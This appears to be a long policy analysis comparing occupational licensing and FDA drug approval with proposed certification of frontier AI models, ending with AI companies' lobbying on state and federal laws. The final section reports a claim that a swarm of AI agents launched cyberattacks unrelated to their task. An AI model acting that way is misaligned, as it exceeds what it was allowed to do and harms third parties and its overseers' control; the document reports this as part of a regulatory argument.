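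State law did not say whether teeth whitening counted as dentistry. Starting in 2006, the dental board sent at least 47 letters telling whitening providers and their suppliers to stop. It did so without proposing a formal rule, which a separate state commission would have had to approve. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime, and the cheaper providers left the market.

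In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the FTC accused the board of breaking competition law, and the board replied that it was exempt because it was a state agency. The Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by people who work in the occupation it regulates is exempt only when the state actively supervises what it does. The three dissenting justices thought that a state agency was exempt regardless of who sat on it.

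Bleach can damage teeth and gums, so some regulation of whitening might have been reasonable. But the dentists on the board were deciding whether their own competitors could stay in business, and nobody independent checked the decision.

### Do customers get a better service?

A licence could be justified if it protected customers from bad work. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, using records from a website where people hire plumbers, electricians and other home-improvement workers. The data covered more than a million requests from 2015, according to *Research*, an article in the builders' magazine JLC.

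Customers paid more attention to a worker's reviews than to whether the website had verified the worker's licence. Stricter state rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with greater customer satisfaction. Farronato and colleagues' 2020 version of the paper measured satisfaction by customers' ratings and whether they used the website again.

Customer ratings are a poor measure of safety, however. A homeowner can tell whether an electrician was polite and the lights work, but not whether the wiring will cause a fire in ten years. Ratings also miss harm to neighbours if the fire spreads, because only customers can leave reviews.

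Studies of health care use more objective measures. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) reviews several of them. In one, Air Force recruits from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than other recruits, although basic dental work appeared to cost more where rules were stricter. Another examined nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can diagnose and treat patients. Where states did not let them prescribe certain controlled drugs, check-ups for healthy children cost more, but infant deaths were no lower. A third found that babies did no better where nurse midwives had to work under a doctor's supervision, and mothers there had more caesareans.

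The evidence is mixed. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) compares doctors and nurse practitioners in emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, where the staff on duty partly determined which of the two a patient saw. On average, the nurse practitioners used more resources and their patients did worse. But a randomly chosen nurse practitioner still did better than a randomly chosen doctor 38 per cent of the time. A professional title is therefore a rough guide to quality, and testing each person's work would give patients better information. A study of child care that Anderson and colleagues mention found that regulation reduced the number of centres but improved the quality of care.

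### Why licensing midwives saved lives

The best evidence that a licence can protect people comes from the licensing of American midwives in the early twentieth century. At the time, about 700 women died for every 100,000 live births. Nearly half of these deaths were from childbed fever, an infection that doctors and midwives could carry on their hands and clothes.

Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began requiring midwives to be licensed. Anderson and colleagues compared deaths in these states before and after the change with deaths in other states over the same years. They found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent, or roughly 50 deaths per 100,000 births. Midwives attended only about 40 per cent of births before the First World War, so if the whole improvement came from those births, the risk to their patients fell by about 18 per cent.

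Anderson and colleagues found no sign that licensing was linked to fewer deaths from tetanus or from blood infections unrelated to childbirth. Those deaths should have fallen too if the states that introduced licences had also been improving hygiene in other ways. City licensing laws were also followed by fewer maternal deaths. The effects on babies are less certain, but deaths fell more among nonwhite babies, whose mothers were more likely to use a midwife.

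Doctors had a stake in the campaign for midwife licensing laws because they competed with midwives for patients, and many wanted to abolish midwifery altogether. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, even though studies from the time found that women were more likely to die with a doctor than with a trained midwife. The laws still saved lives, although their supporters included both of Yandle's groups, the "bootleggers" who profit from a regulation and the "Baptists" who support it on moral grounds.

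Licensing midwives worked partly because simple precautions could do a great deal of good. South Carolina taught midwives basic cleanliness and how to recognise a dangerous birth. Mississippi did not require an exam, but judged applicants partly on whether they called a doctor when something went wrong. Before these laws, anyone could work as a midwife, so there were many easy improvements to make. The dentists and nurse practitioners in the modern studies had already trained for years, and the rules studied added only a little more.

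Mothers also had no good way to find out which midwives were safe. An untrained midwife typically attended one or two births a year. With about one death in 140 births, a midwife who attended two a year would lose a patient about once in 70 years. Even a careless midwife could therefore have a perfect record, so reviews from past patients would not have helped much.

The licence does not seem to have caused a shortage of trained midwives. Their number rose slightly, though the increase could be due to chance. Nobody counted the relatives and neighbours who helped at a birth now and then, and many of them probably stopped. But a licensed midwife in the northern states might attend 50 births a year, so a few could replace many occasional helpers.

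Licensing can increase supply if the alternative is a ban or an unclear legal position. Kiser studied American births between 1989 and 2021 and found that home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent when states licensed midwives who were not nurses. Kiser found little evidence that licensing affected the health of mothers or babies. A published test for AI models could likewise let in more companies if it replaced approved-customer lists like those of June 2026.

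### What carries over to AI companies

The wage and employment figures can't be used to predict AI prices. An electrician can do only so many jobs a week, so fewer electricians means less work gets done. But an AI company can often rent more computers and serve a departed rival's customers. The main danger is then weaker competition, as in the model with three and four firms, and customers may notice higher prices before any shortage.

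A few AI companies would also find it easier to organise against newcomers than lawyers do. The United States has more than a million lawyers, so one more makes almost no difference to any of them.

Licensed lawyers don't have to retake the bar exam when the pass mark goes up, so a harder exam burdens only newcomers. Incumbent AI companies may not get the same advantage, because they frequently release new models. If each model needs a certificate, incumbents must meet the higher standard too, which makes a harder test a much less attractive way to keep others out. They would have the lawyers' advantage if the rules exempted their existing models or approved their updates with little review.

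The results on who writes the standard are more directly relevant. North Carolina's dentists regulated their own competitors, which AI companies would not do under current proposals. But many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them, and a certifier will need their help. Their advice may be excellent and still favour methods that only the largest companies can afford. If a state let a panel of AI company employees decide who could enter the market, the panel could also be subject to antitrust law, as the dental board was, unless state officials properly supervised its decisions.

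The studies of quality are least informative about catastrophic risks. Customer satisfaction is no evidence that a model won't help someone make a biological weapon, and Kleiner and Soltas leave harm to third parties out of their calculation. Midwife licensing is a closer comparison, because buyers can't learn about rare disasters from experience and developers have faced few binding safety tests so far. But public health officials in 1920 knew that clean hands prevented infection, and they could count the deaths. Some AI precautions are similarly well understood, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. For loss of human control, however, there is no record of past disasters to show whether developers who pass a test are safer than those who fail it.

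## Evidence from drug approval

Drug approval resembles the tests Amodei proposes for frontier models more closely than a bar exam does, because a regulator examines each product before anyone may sell it. In the United States that regulator is the FDA, and there are detailed records of the prices, shortages and deaths that followed its decisions.

### Exclusivity without a patent

A patent lets an inventor sue people who copy the invention. Exclusivity, a separate protection that comes with FDA approval, bars the agency from approving a competing version for a set period, whether or not anyone holds a patent. The period is generally five years for a new active ingredient and three years for a change that needed new clinical trials. It is seven years for an "orphan" drug, one for a disease that affects fewer than 200,000 Americans, as *Drug Price and Health Policy Knowledge Influence Prescription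 Behavior in Orphan Diseases* explains. Congress offers these periods as a reward for running expensive trials, whose results competitors could otherwise use for free. A company without exclusivity can also be alone in a market if nobody else has obtained approval.

### Old drugs that suddenly needed approval

Some medicines are older than the approval system. Federal law has required proof of safety since 1938 and proof of effectiveness since 1962. FDA's *Marketed Unapproved Drugs* (2011) estimates that perhaps several thousand unapproved products were still on sale decades later. In 2006 the agency started the Unapproved Drugs Initiative to make manufacturers apply for approval or withdraw these products.

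Applying for FDA approval gave a manufacturer a chance to sell its drug without competitors for a time. Once the FDA approved one company's version of a drug, it would normally wait about a year and then act against the unapproved versions. Karst (2020), in *In a Surprise Move, the Trump Administration Ends FDA's "Unapproved Drugs Initiative"*, reprints the agency's example. If the grace period lasts one year and a second company needs two years to win approval, the first has the market to itself for a year. The FDA wrote that it hoped this would encourage companies to be the first to win approval.

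The FDA deliberately created scarcity to reward companies for doing the safety work. The size of the reward depended on a period that began with the first approval, however far behind the second applicant was. The FRONTIER Act's one-year period for hiring an IVO would work in much the same way.

### The price of colchicine

People have taken colchicine for centuries to treat gout, a painful inflammation of the joints. It also controls familial Mediterranean fever, a rare hereditary disease. URL Pharma ran a one-week trial with 185 patients, and in July 2009 the FDA approved its brand, Colcrys. The agency granted Colcrys three years of exclusivity for gout and seven for the fever.

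According to KFF Health News' *The High Price of FDA Approval*, URL Pharma distributed unapproved colchicine itself until 2006 and later sued to force other companies' unapproved versions off the market. It had already done this with quinine, a malaria drug, after which the FDA halted sales of the competing products. In autumn 2010, the FDA removed the other versions of colchicine too.

Ly, Giuriato and Song's *Changes in Prescription Drug and Health Care Use Over 9 Years* followed gout patients with employer insurance. The table combines its figures with the price Medicaid paid, taken from RheumNow's *Colchicine Approval Took a Huge Toll on CMS* (2020). Medicaid is the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

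| Measure | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Price per prescription | $11.25 (2009) | $190.49 (2011) |
| Patient's share of that price | $7.37 (2009) | $39.49 (2011) |
| Medicaid price per pill | $0.24 (2008) | $4.20 (after approval) |
| Colchicine pills per patient per year | 35.0 (2009) | 27.3 (2011), 22.6 (2019) |
| Emergency visits for gout per patient per year | 0.11 (2009) | 0.13 (2011), 0.20 (2015), 0.17 (2019) |

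The price per prescription rose about seventeenfold. Americans filled roughly 3.5 million colchicine prescriptions in 2009. If 3 million a year had each cost $179 more, the extra spending would have been over $500 million a year, before any rebates. The trial must have cost far less, since even at $50,000 a patient, a generous guess, it would have come to about $9 million. URL Pharma also paid for studies of how colchicine interacts with other drugs.

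Ly and colleagues found that patients made about 40 per cent more emergency visits for gout in 2011–2019 than before the removal, after adjusting for age, health and other differences. Visits fell somewhat after new competitors arrived in 2015, which fits the idea that high prices had kept people from treating their gout. But the study mostly compares earlier years with later ones, so other changes in health care could explain part of the rise. Patients also took more allopurinol, which prevents attacks, so some of the move away from colchicine may have helped them.

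The FDA banned five brands of colchicine, leaving one. *Colchicine brand switching in FMF patients* (Jagger and McGonagle, 2013) describes a "therapeutic crisis" in which some patients with familial Mediterranean fever (FMF) reacted differently to the remaining brand. URL Pharma did offer a three-month supply for $15 to patients with incomes below three times the poverty level.

FDA approval led to the first jump in colchicine's price, but the price stayed high after the three years of exclusivity for gout in large part because URL Pharma also obtained patents running until 2029. By 2020 more than six independent generic versions had FDA approval, but none was on sale, according to U.S. Pharmacist (2020). Brand-name companies set the prices of the only generics patients could buy. Healio's *Colchicine prices remain high despite introduction of generics* (2020) reports that Medicaid spent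 $32.2 million on colchicine in 2017 and would have spent $2.1 million at the old prices.

### What the approval taught doctors

The review did produce useful safety knowledge. According to FDA's *Colchicine (marketed as Colcrys) Information*, some patients had died on normal doses of colchicine because they were also taking a drug that interacts with it, such as the antibiotic clarithromycin. The agency told KFF Health News that it had reports of 120 deaths from such interactions. The trial also showed that a much lower dose than doctors had traditionally prescribed worked equally well with fewer side effects.

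URL Pharma's chief executive argued that it was unfair to compare Colcrys with products whose makers had done none of this work. Yet the FDA found the dangerous interactions partly in existing reports and published papers. Only the dosing result clearly needed a new trial, and that trial was small enough that a public agency could have paid for it.

Doctors also don't seem to have acted on the new warnings, at least at first. *Reductions in Use of Colchicine after FDA Enforcement of Market Exclusivity* (Kesselheim, Franklin and colleagues, 2015) found that patients received colchicine together with clarithromycin as often after the FDA acted as before, but that fewer newly diagnosed patients started on colchicine. The study didn't measure whether doctors switched to the lower dose, which may have been the larger benefit.

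### Prices and shortages of other old drugs

Colchicine was an extreme case. Gupta and co-authors studied all 34 drugs that the initiative affected between 2006 and 2015, comparing the two years before the FDA acted (or a company volunteered for approval) with the two years after. Among the 26 drugs with price data, the median price increase was 37 per cent. The number of drugs in shortage rose from 17 to 25. The median shortage lengthened from 31 days to 217, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

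*Study Finds FDA Action on Unapproved Drugs Led to Higher Prices* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the prices of ten products that won approval rose by a median of 122 per cent. Nineteen of the 34 drugs gained at least one approved version, but only two of those approvals were based on new clinical trials. For the others, companies reviewed existing research or showed that their product delivered as much of the drug to the body as an existing one. The public therefore paid more for most of these drugs without learning much about whether they worked.

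The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, later objected that Gupta and co-authors had not adjusted prices for inflation. Inflation can explain only a small part of the increase, since at 2 per cent a year it adds about 8 per cent over four years. The study's lack of a comparison group is a bigger weakness. Shortages of many drugs grew in the United States around 2010 and 2011, including drugs the initiative did not cover.

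Hospitals saw larger price increases for some products. Vizient, which buys supplies for hospitals, found that the prices of four drugs approved since 2013 had risen by between 525 and 1,644 per cent. The American Hospital Association, which reported the finding, said hospitals had used these drugs "for years" (AHA 2020). Because Vizient negotiates for buyers, it may have chosen drugs with unusually large increases.

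### How the initiative ended and then continued

In November 2020 the outgoing Trump administration announced that it was ending the initiative, which it blamed for high prices. HHS withdrew the FDA's guide, apparently without consulting the agency. Karst thought the explanation was "a bunch of malarkey", partly because Gupta and co-authors had never recommended ending the initiative. They had suggested longer grace periods, so that more manufacturers could win approval before the unapproved versions disappeared. They had also suggested that the first company guarantee supply and a fair price.

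Six months later the Biden administration reversed the decision. HHS's *Termination of the Food and Drug Administration's Unapproved Drugs Initiative* (2021) called the earlier announcement legally and factually inaccurate. It also defended the initiative on safety grounds. The FDA had learned of 21 deaths of children under two who had taken products containing carbinoxamine, an antihistamine, and of 93 deaths linked to unapproved quinine.

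Competition had returned for both drugs by February 2021, when patients could choose among six approved carbinoxamine products and five approved quinine capsules. An approval system need not limit a drug to one seller permanently, though quinine took about fifteen years to go from one approved product to five.

The one-year timetable never came back. FDA's *Unapproved Drugs* still lists the guide as withdrawn, but the agency continues to encourage applications and remove unapproved drugs. The FDA acknowledges on that page that a sole approved source may charge more, and says it has no power over prices. Companies still try to use their approvals to get unapproved competitors off the market. When Sun Pharma won approval for a version of phenobarbital, a seizure drug on sale since 1940, it asked the FDA to have the unapproved versions recalled, according to a notice in Pink Sheet's *Sept. 19,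 2011*. Sun said that ingredients in those products put newborn babies at risk, which may be true, though the company would also profit from a recall.

### Petitions, samples and payments

A company with an approved drug can also use the approval process against later competitors. These are usually generic manufacturers, which don't have to repeat the original trials and only have to show that their copies are equivalent to the brand-name drug.

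One tactic is the citizen petition, a formal request to the FDA that anyone can file. A brand-name company may ask the agency to require extra tests from generic manufacturers, and the FDA's scientists must then study the request and reply. Carrier and Minniti (2016), in *Citizen Petitions*, examined petitions from 2011 to 2015 that could have delayed a generic. Brand-name companies filed 92 per cent of them, and the FDA denied 92 per cent. Many arrived within months of the date the brand's patent or exclusivity would expire.

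According to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lawsuit, ViroPharma, which made the antibiotic Vancocin, sent the FDA 43 submissions from 2006 onwards. The FDA rejected the company's arguments in 2012 and approved generics the same day. The FTC lost its case because ViroPharma had stopped making submissions before the FTC sued, so the courts never decided whether the submissions were a sham.

A high denial rate for petitions does not show how much they delay generics. Since 2007 the law has barred the FDA from delaying a generic because of a petition unless public health requires it, and the agency's reports to Congress list only a few such delays a year. But a petition costs little compared with a month of sales, so a company might file one even with a 90 per cent chance of failure.

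Companies have also refused to sell samples. A generic manufacturer needs perhaps 1,500 to 5,000 units of the original drug for its comparison tests. The FDA requires safety programmes that limit who can buy some dangerous medicines, and brand-name makers have cited these programmes as a reason to turn generic companies away. Celgene sold thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, under such a programme. Mylan spent years trying to buy samples and sued in 2014, and Celgene settled in 2019 for $62 million.

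Congress passed the CREATES Act that December. It lets a generic manufacturer sue for enough samples on ordinary commercial terms. If a company refused to supply them without good reason, a court can make it pay a penalty linked to its sales of the drug. The law left the safety programmes in place. It had become clear that a programme could protect patients without restricting who could test a competing product.

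A third tactic is to pay the competitor. When a generic company challenges a patent, the brand-name company can settle by paying it to stay out of the market for a few years. The model of three and four AI providers shows why both sides may agree. If the fourth provider enters, it earns $256,000 a month and the three incumbents together lose $432,000. If the incumbents instead pay it $300,000 a month to stay out, all four companies are better off, but users keep paying the higher price of a three-provider market.

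American law made such deals more attractive by giving the first generic company to challenge a patent 180 days without other generic competitors. The 180 days begin only when that company starts selling, so paying it to wait could delay the others too. Congress later added conditions under which the first challenger loses the 180 days. The FTC estimated in 2010 that these deals cost consumers $3.5 billion a year. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that large payments of this kind can break competition law, even if the patent might be valid.

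### Daraprim

In the summer of 2015 Turing Pharmaceuticals, run by Martin Shkreli, bought the American rights to Daraprim and raised the price from $13.50 a tablet to $750. Daraprim treats toxoplasmosis, an infection that can kill people with weak immune systems. The FDA had approved the drug in 1953, and no patent or exclusivity still protected it.

Any company could have applied to sell a generic version of Daraprim, but none had obtained approval. The drug had few patients, and at the old price a newcomer could hardly expect to recover the cost of an application. Approval is a fixed cost, like the certification cost in the model, and in a small market it can keep out everyone except the firm that has already paid it. Daraprim's lack of a generic was not unusual. *Generic Drug Policy In The U.S.*, a Yale thesis, examined 210 drugs open to generic competition and found that 36 had no approved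 generic.

At $750 a tablet, the market became worth entering, so Turing needed other ways to keep competitors out. A federal court later found that the company had restricted distribution to keep samples away from generic manufacturers and had used exclusive contracts to stop suppliers of the active ingredient from selling to them. This strategy raised rivals' costs largely through the approval rules, because a generic company cannot apply without samples and an approved supplier. The FDA approved the first generic in February 2020, more than four years after the price rise. In 2022 the court ordered Shkreli to pay $64.6 million and banned him from the drug industry for life.

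In 2020, HHS blamed the Unapproved Drugs Initiative for the price of Daraprim. HHS admitted in its 2021 notice that this was wrong, since the drug had been approved for decades. Removing exclusivity would not have helped either. Patients needed a second manufacturer to apply for approval, and a review quick enough to make applying worthwhile.

### When drug makers paid for more reviewers

Drug companies have also paid to make approval faster. In the 1980s, the FDA often took more than two years to review a new drug. Companies resisted paying for reviews until Congress promised that the fees would add to the FDA's existing funding instead of replacing it. They then accepted the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992. The FDA hired hundreds of reviewers and agreed to review deadlines. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the median approval time for ordinary new drugs fell from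 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

These companies were like the AI incumbent that needs a certificate for every new model. Each wanted its own next product reviewed sooner. A faster FDA also helped other companies, but mostly to sell different drugs, so these companies lost little business to them.

Generic companies had less obvious reasons to agree, because their products compete directly. But they accepted about $1.5 billion in fees over five years under the Generic Drug User Fee Amendments (GDUFA) of 2012, when more than 2,800 applications for new generics were awaiting review. A typical generic company sells some drugs and has applied to sell others, so it is an incumbent in some markets and an entrant in others. It may gain more from its own approvals than it loses from its competitors'.

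By 2016 the FDA had acted on more than 90 per cent of the backlog, though an action could be a request for more information. The GAO reported that the average length of the first round of review fell from 26 months for applications filed in 2013 to about 14 months for those filed in 2015. Most applications still needed more than one round.

Faster reviews could mean worse ones. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their data. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained at least 140,000 years of life from earlier access under PDUFA and lost at most 56,000 to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. On those figures, the extra reviewers were well worth having, but AI certifiers might need firmer protection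 against last-minute rushing.

The fees themselves can favour large firms. A company seeking approval for a new drug with clinical data paid about $4.7 million in the 2026 budget year. A large company can easily afford that, but a start-up might struggle to, so the law waives the fee for a small business's first application. GDUFA at first charged factories the same annual fee regardless of how much they produced, and small manufacturers complained. Since 2017 companies have also paid a yearly fee based on how many approved generics they own. A company with up to five pays 10 per cent of the full rate, and one with 20 or more pays all of it. Large companies still pay less per drug, since a company with one drug pays 10 per cent of the full fee for it, while a company with 200 pays 0.5 per cent for each.

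### What four months are worth

Priority review vouchers put a market price on faster review because their owners can sell them. Since 2007 the FDA has given vouchers to companies that win approval for treatments for certain neglected diseases, at first tropical diseases and later also rare diseases of children. A voucher lets its owner have another drug reviewed in about six months instead of ten.

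The first voucher sale, in 2014, brought $67.5 million, and a year later AbbVie paid $350 million for one. Prices then settled at around $100 million as Congress created more kinds of voucher and the supply grew. In late 2025, after the largest of the programmes had lapsed, they rose to around $200 million, or $50 million for each month saved.

Part of a voucher's value comes from selling a good drug sooner, while its patent lasts. But a voucher can also let one applicant overtake another. Sanofi and Regeneron bought that first voucher to speed up the review of a cholesterol drug that was behind a similar Amgen drug in the queue. The FDA approved theirs in July 2015, about a month before Amgen's.

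The proceeds from selling a voucher go to the seller, while the FDA collects only an extra fee of a few million dollars. FDA officials have complained that vouchers pull reviewers away from drugs that matter more to public health. In July 2025 the agency's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, offered a different kind of voucher to companies that charged Americans no more than foreigners. These would cut review to one or two months, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA floats fast-track incentives for drugmakers that lower prices*. Lower prices may be a worthy goal, but they have nothing to do with whether a drug is safe. An AI certifier that could grant faster reviews for good behaviour unrelated to safety would have a great deal of power over its applicants.

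### What stricter approval cost and what it prevented

American drug laws have mostly followed disasters. In 1937 a company dissolved an early antibiotic in a poisonous liquid and killed more than 100 people. No law had required it to test the mixture, so in 1938 Congress made companies show that new drugs were safe.

Thalidomide led to the next big reform. Doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave it to pregnant women for nausea, and around 10,000 children were born with severe defects. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data were inadequate and repeatedly sent the application back for more evidence. The drug never went on sale there, but the company had distributed samples through doctors, and a small number of American children were affected. Kelsey's delay would have looked like slow bureaucracy to a competitor or an impatient investor.

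Before 1962, companies could sell a new drug if the FDA failed to object in time. That year Congress required them to prove that the drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs then fell from about 42 a year to 16, whereas earlier trends predicted that it would stay above 40. Patients lost the benefit of the missing drugs, and Peltzman found little sign that they wasted less money on useless ones. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all their spending on drugs.

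Critics doubted that the law caused the whole decline. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Something other than the American law must have been making new drugs harder to find.

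Peltzman also assumed that doctors would quickly notice when a drug did not work. After 1962 the FDA reviewed more than 3,400 products it had approved only for safety and found over 1,000 of them ineffective. Doctors had evidently gone on prescribing many of these. Since the 1938 law had been enough to keep thalidomide off the American market, Peltzman's estimate reflects the cost of proving that drugs work more than the cost of testing them for safety.

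Atal, Cuesta and Sæthre (2022), in *Quality Regulation and Competition*, look directly at how a quality test affects competition. Chile began requiring generic manufacturers to prove that their drugs were equivalent to the originals, and phased in the rule drug by drug. The different dates allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the rule from other changes. They estimate that it reduced the number of drugs on the market by 25 per cent, raised average prices by 10 per cent and cut sales by 20 per cent.

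The rule could have lowered prices, since patients who trust generics have less reason to pay for a brand. In Chile the cost of the tests outweighed this effect, especially in small markets, where the same testing costs were spread over fewer sales. This happened without any cap on the number of manufacturers. Some of the products that disappeared may have been bad, and Atal and co-authors measured prices and sales, not patients' health, so their results don't settle whether the rule was worthwhile.

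### How AI models differ from drugs

URL Pharma needed a week to find out whether a lower dose of colchicine relieved pain. Drug trials usually measure an outcome like this, which doctors can count and the company and the FDA can agree on beforehand. AI testers can count how often a model helps with a simulated cyberattack, but they have no comparable measure of whether it will escape human control next year. When the standard is vague, a reviewer can more easily delay one applicant and not another, and outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the reviewer had a good reason.

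Drug approval also offers later applicants a cheap route. A generic manufacturer can rely on the first company's trials because both products contain the same active ingredient. No two AI models are the same in that sense, even if they perform equally well, so an entrant would probably need its own full assessment. In that respect, an AI certificate could protect incumbents for longer than drug approval does.

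AI models have short commercial lives, so most of the rent from certifying them would probably come from the wait for approval rather than from exclusivity. Colchicine sold at a high price for years, while a frontier model may be overtaken within months. Three years of exclusivity would be worth little to a company if nobody wanted its model after one. But a four-month delay, which drug companies pay up to hundreds of millions of dollars to avoid, could cover most of the time in which an entrant's model was competitive.

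Finally, a dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it, so Peltzman could compare only patients' gains and losses. The same calculation for AI would miss the harm to people who don't use it, which could be most of the damage. Estimates like Peltzman's can suggest how much users would lose from a slow AI approval system, but they cannot show how strict the system should be.

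## What leading AI companies have asked governments for

Drug makers have used the approval process to keep competitors out, and they have paid for more reviewers. An AI company could do either, and its requests to governments are some evidence of which it wants. It may be trying to protect a scarcity rent, make AI safer or escape regulation, and each motive would lead it to prefer different details in a law.

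| Detail of the law | Protecting a rent | Worried about safety | Avoiding regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test | Costly for everyone | Strict, and binding on the company itself | Weak or voluntary |
| Certifiers | Few | As many competent ones as possible | Any, including lenient ones |
| Small firms | No relief | Relief if their models pose little danger | No strong view |
| Products already on sale | Exempt | Tested like the rest | Exempt |
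| State laws | Keep those that burden entrants | Keep them unless the federal law is stronger | Override them |

Relief for small firms is weaker evidence than the others because it costs incumbents little. They would lose far more money to a well-funded company with a comparable model, like the fourth provider in the running example, than to a start-up with ten employees.

### OpenAI's retreat from licensing

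In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. At the time, only a handful of companies could have trained a system that needed such a licence. OpenAI said the same month that companies and open-source projects should be free to build less capable models without licences or audits.

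OpenAI's 2023 request for licensing would have suited a company that feared a catastrophe or one that feared competitors. By March 2025 OpenAI had moved away from the idea, and it asked the Trump administration to protect AI companies from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with federal testers. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI had more strong competitors by then, so a scarce licence would have been worth more to it than in 2023. Its reversal therefore looks like an attempt to avoid regulation, although a licence had also become much harder to get through Congress.

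OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have cost large AI companies money. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, hire an auditor every year and be able to shut a model down. The three companies' opposition is informative because they should have welcomed the bill if costly rules protect incumbents. Anthropic CEO Amodei recalled in a December 2026 post that all the big companies hated the bill, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026).

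Amodei expected a veto unless at least one large company stayed neutral. He drafted several alternative versions of the bill himself, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments and called Governor Gavin Newsom. In the letter, Anthropic asked legislators to drop a planned state agency and most penalties for conduct that had not yet caused harm. Legislators made many of the changes, and Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom still vetoed the bill.

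Anthropic's amendments weakened the bill, as a company trying to avoid regulation would want, but such a company could more easily have joined everyone else in opposing it.

### Transparency laws that spare small firms

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and applies its stricter requirements only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the law and praised its exemptions for start-ups and smaller companies, which suggests it wasn't trying to burden newcomers.

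Endorsing the law required little change from Anthropic, however. The company described it as formalising practices that responsible labs already followed, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar policies. A rule that the leading companies already meet, and that small ones need not meet, drives nobody out of the market and so creates no rent. But supporting such a rule is also weak evidence that a company cares about safety. Anthropic said it supported the law because labs under competitive pressure might otherwise quietly abandon their commitments.

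According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that revenue thresholds free them from the burden. They may be right, because a large customer can require a small supplier to provide the same documents that the law requires from a big one, and a growing company has to prepare before it reaches the threshold.

OpenAI took a different approach to SB 53, asking Newsom in August 2025 to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed either the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such federal agreements. The proposal would have turned an existing relationship with the government into a legal advantage, though it differed from grandfathering because it would have exempted companies rather than old products. It would also have spared companies duplicate paperwork, which is a more ordinary reason for asking.

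Anthropic later campaigned for laws stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, according to Amodei's post. Amodei also believes the company played a key part in passing the Illinois law that requires yearly audits. Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed over the Massachusetts bill. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI objected to the bill's AI provisions and asked legislators to consider a requirement like the one in Illinois. Incumbents protecting a shared rent would probably agree on more than this.

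### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

By June 2026 Amodei thought transparency laws and export controls were no longer enough. That month he and Anthropic proposed mandatory testing for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as companies above those thresholds.

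Anthropic was thus asking for rules that would apply to itself. But the spending test would also catch a newcomer that had raised a lot of money and sold nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress, that newcomer would not need an IVO assessment until it had earned more than $5 billion over three years. Anthropic's thresholds are therefore harder than the bill's on the kind of entrant that incumbents have most reason to fear. They also make sense as a safety measure, because a model with few customers can be just as dangerous as one with many.

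The proposals on evaluators are harder to explain as attempts to protect incumbents' rents. Companies would have six months to hire at least one independent evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. The framework also called on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators, fund them and give them enough access to frontier models. More funding would increase certification capacity, which would shorten the wait for entrants as well as incumbents.

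### September: OpenAI backs audits and Amodei asks for a slowdown

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits of the largest developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time OpenAI had supported such a federal requirement.

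OpenAI and a few other companies would have to pay for the Act's heaviest duties, while smaller competitors would not, so the endorsement doesn't seem aimed at protecting a rent. It may still be aimed at avoiding regulation, because the Act would also stop states from imposing their own duties in several areas. An earlier draft would have banned state regulation of AI model development for three years, and many in the industry favoured overriding state laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A company that expected strict laws in several states might well accept one federal audit instead. Lehane endorsed only parts of the bill, which leaves both explanations open.

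A few days earlier, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had recently launched cyberattacks unrelated to their task. He wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same continuing access as employees. The evaluators would check the training process as well as the finished model, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states.

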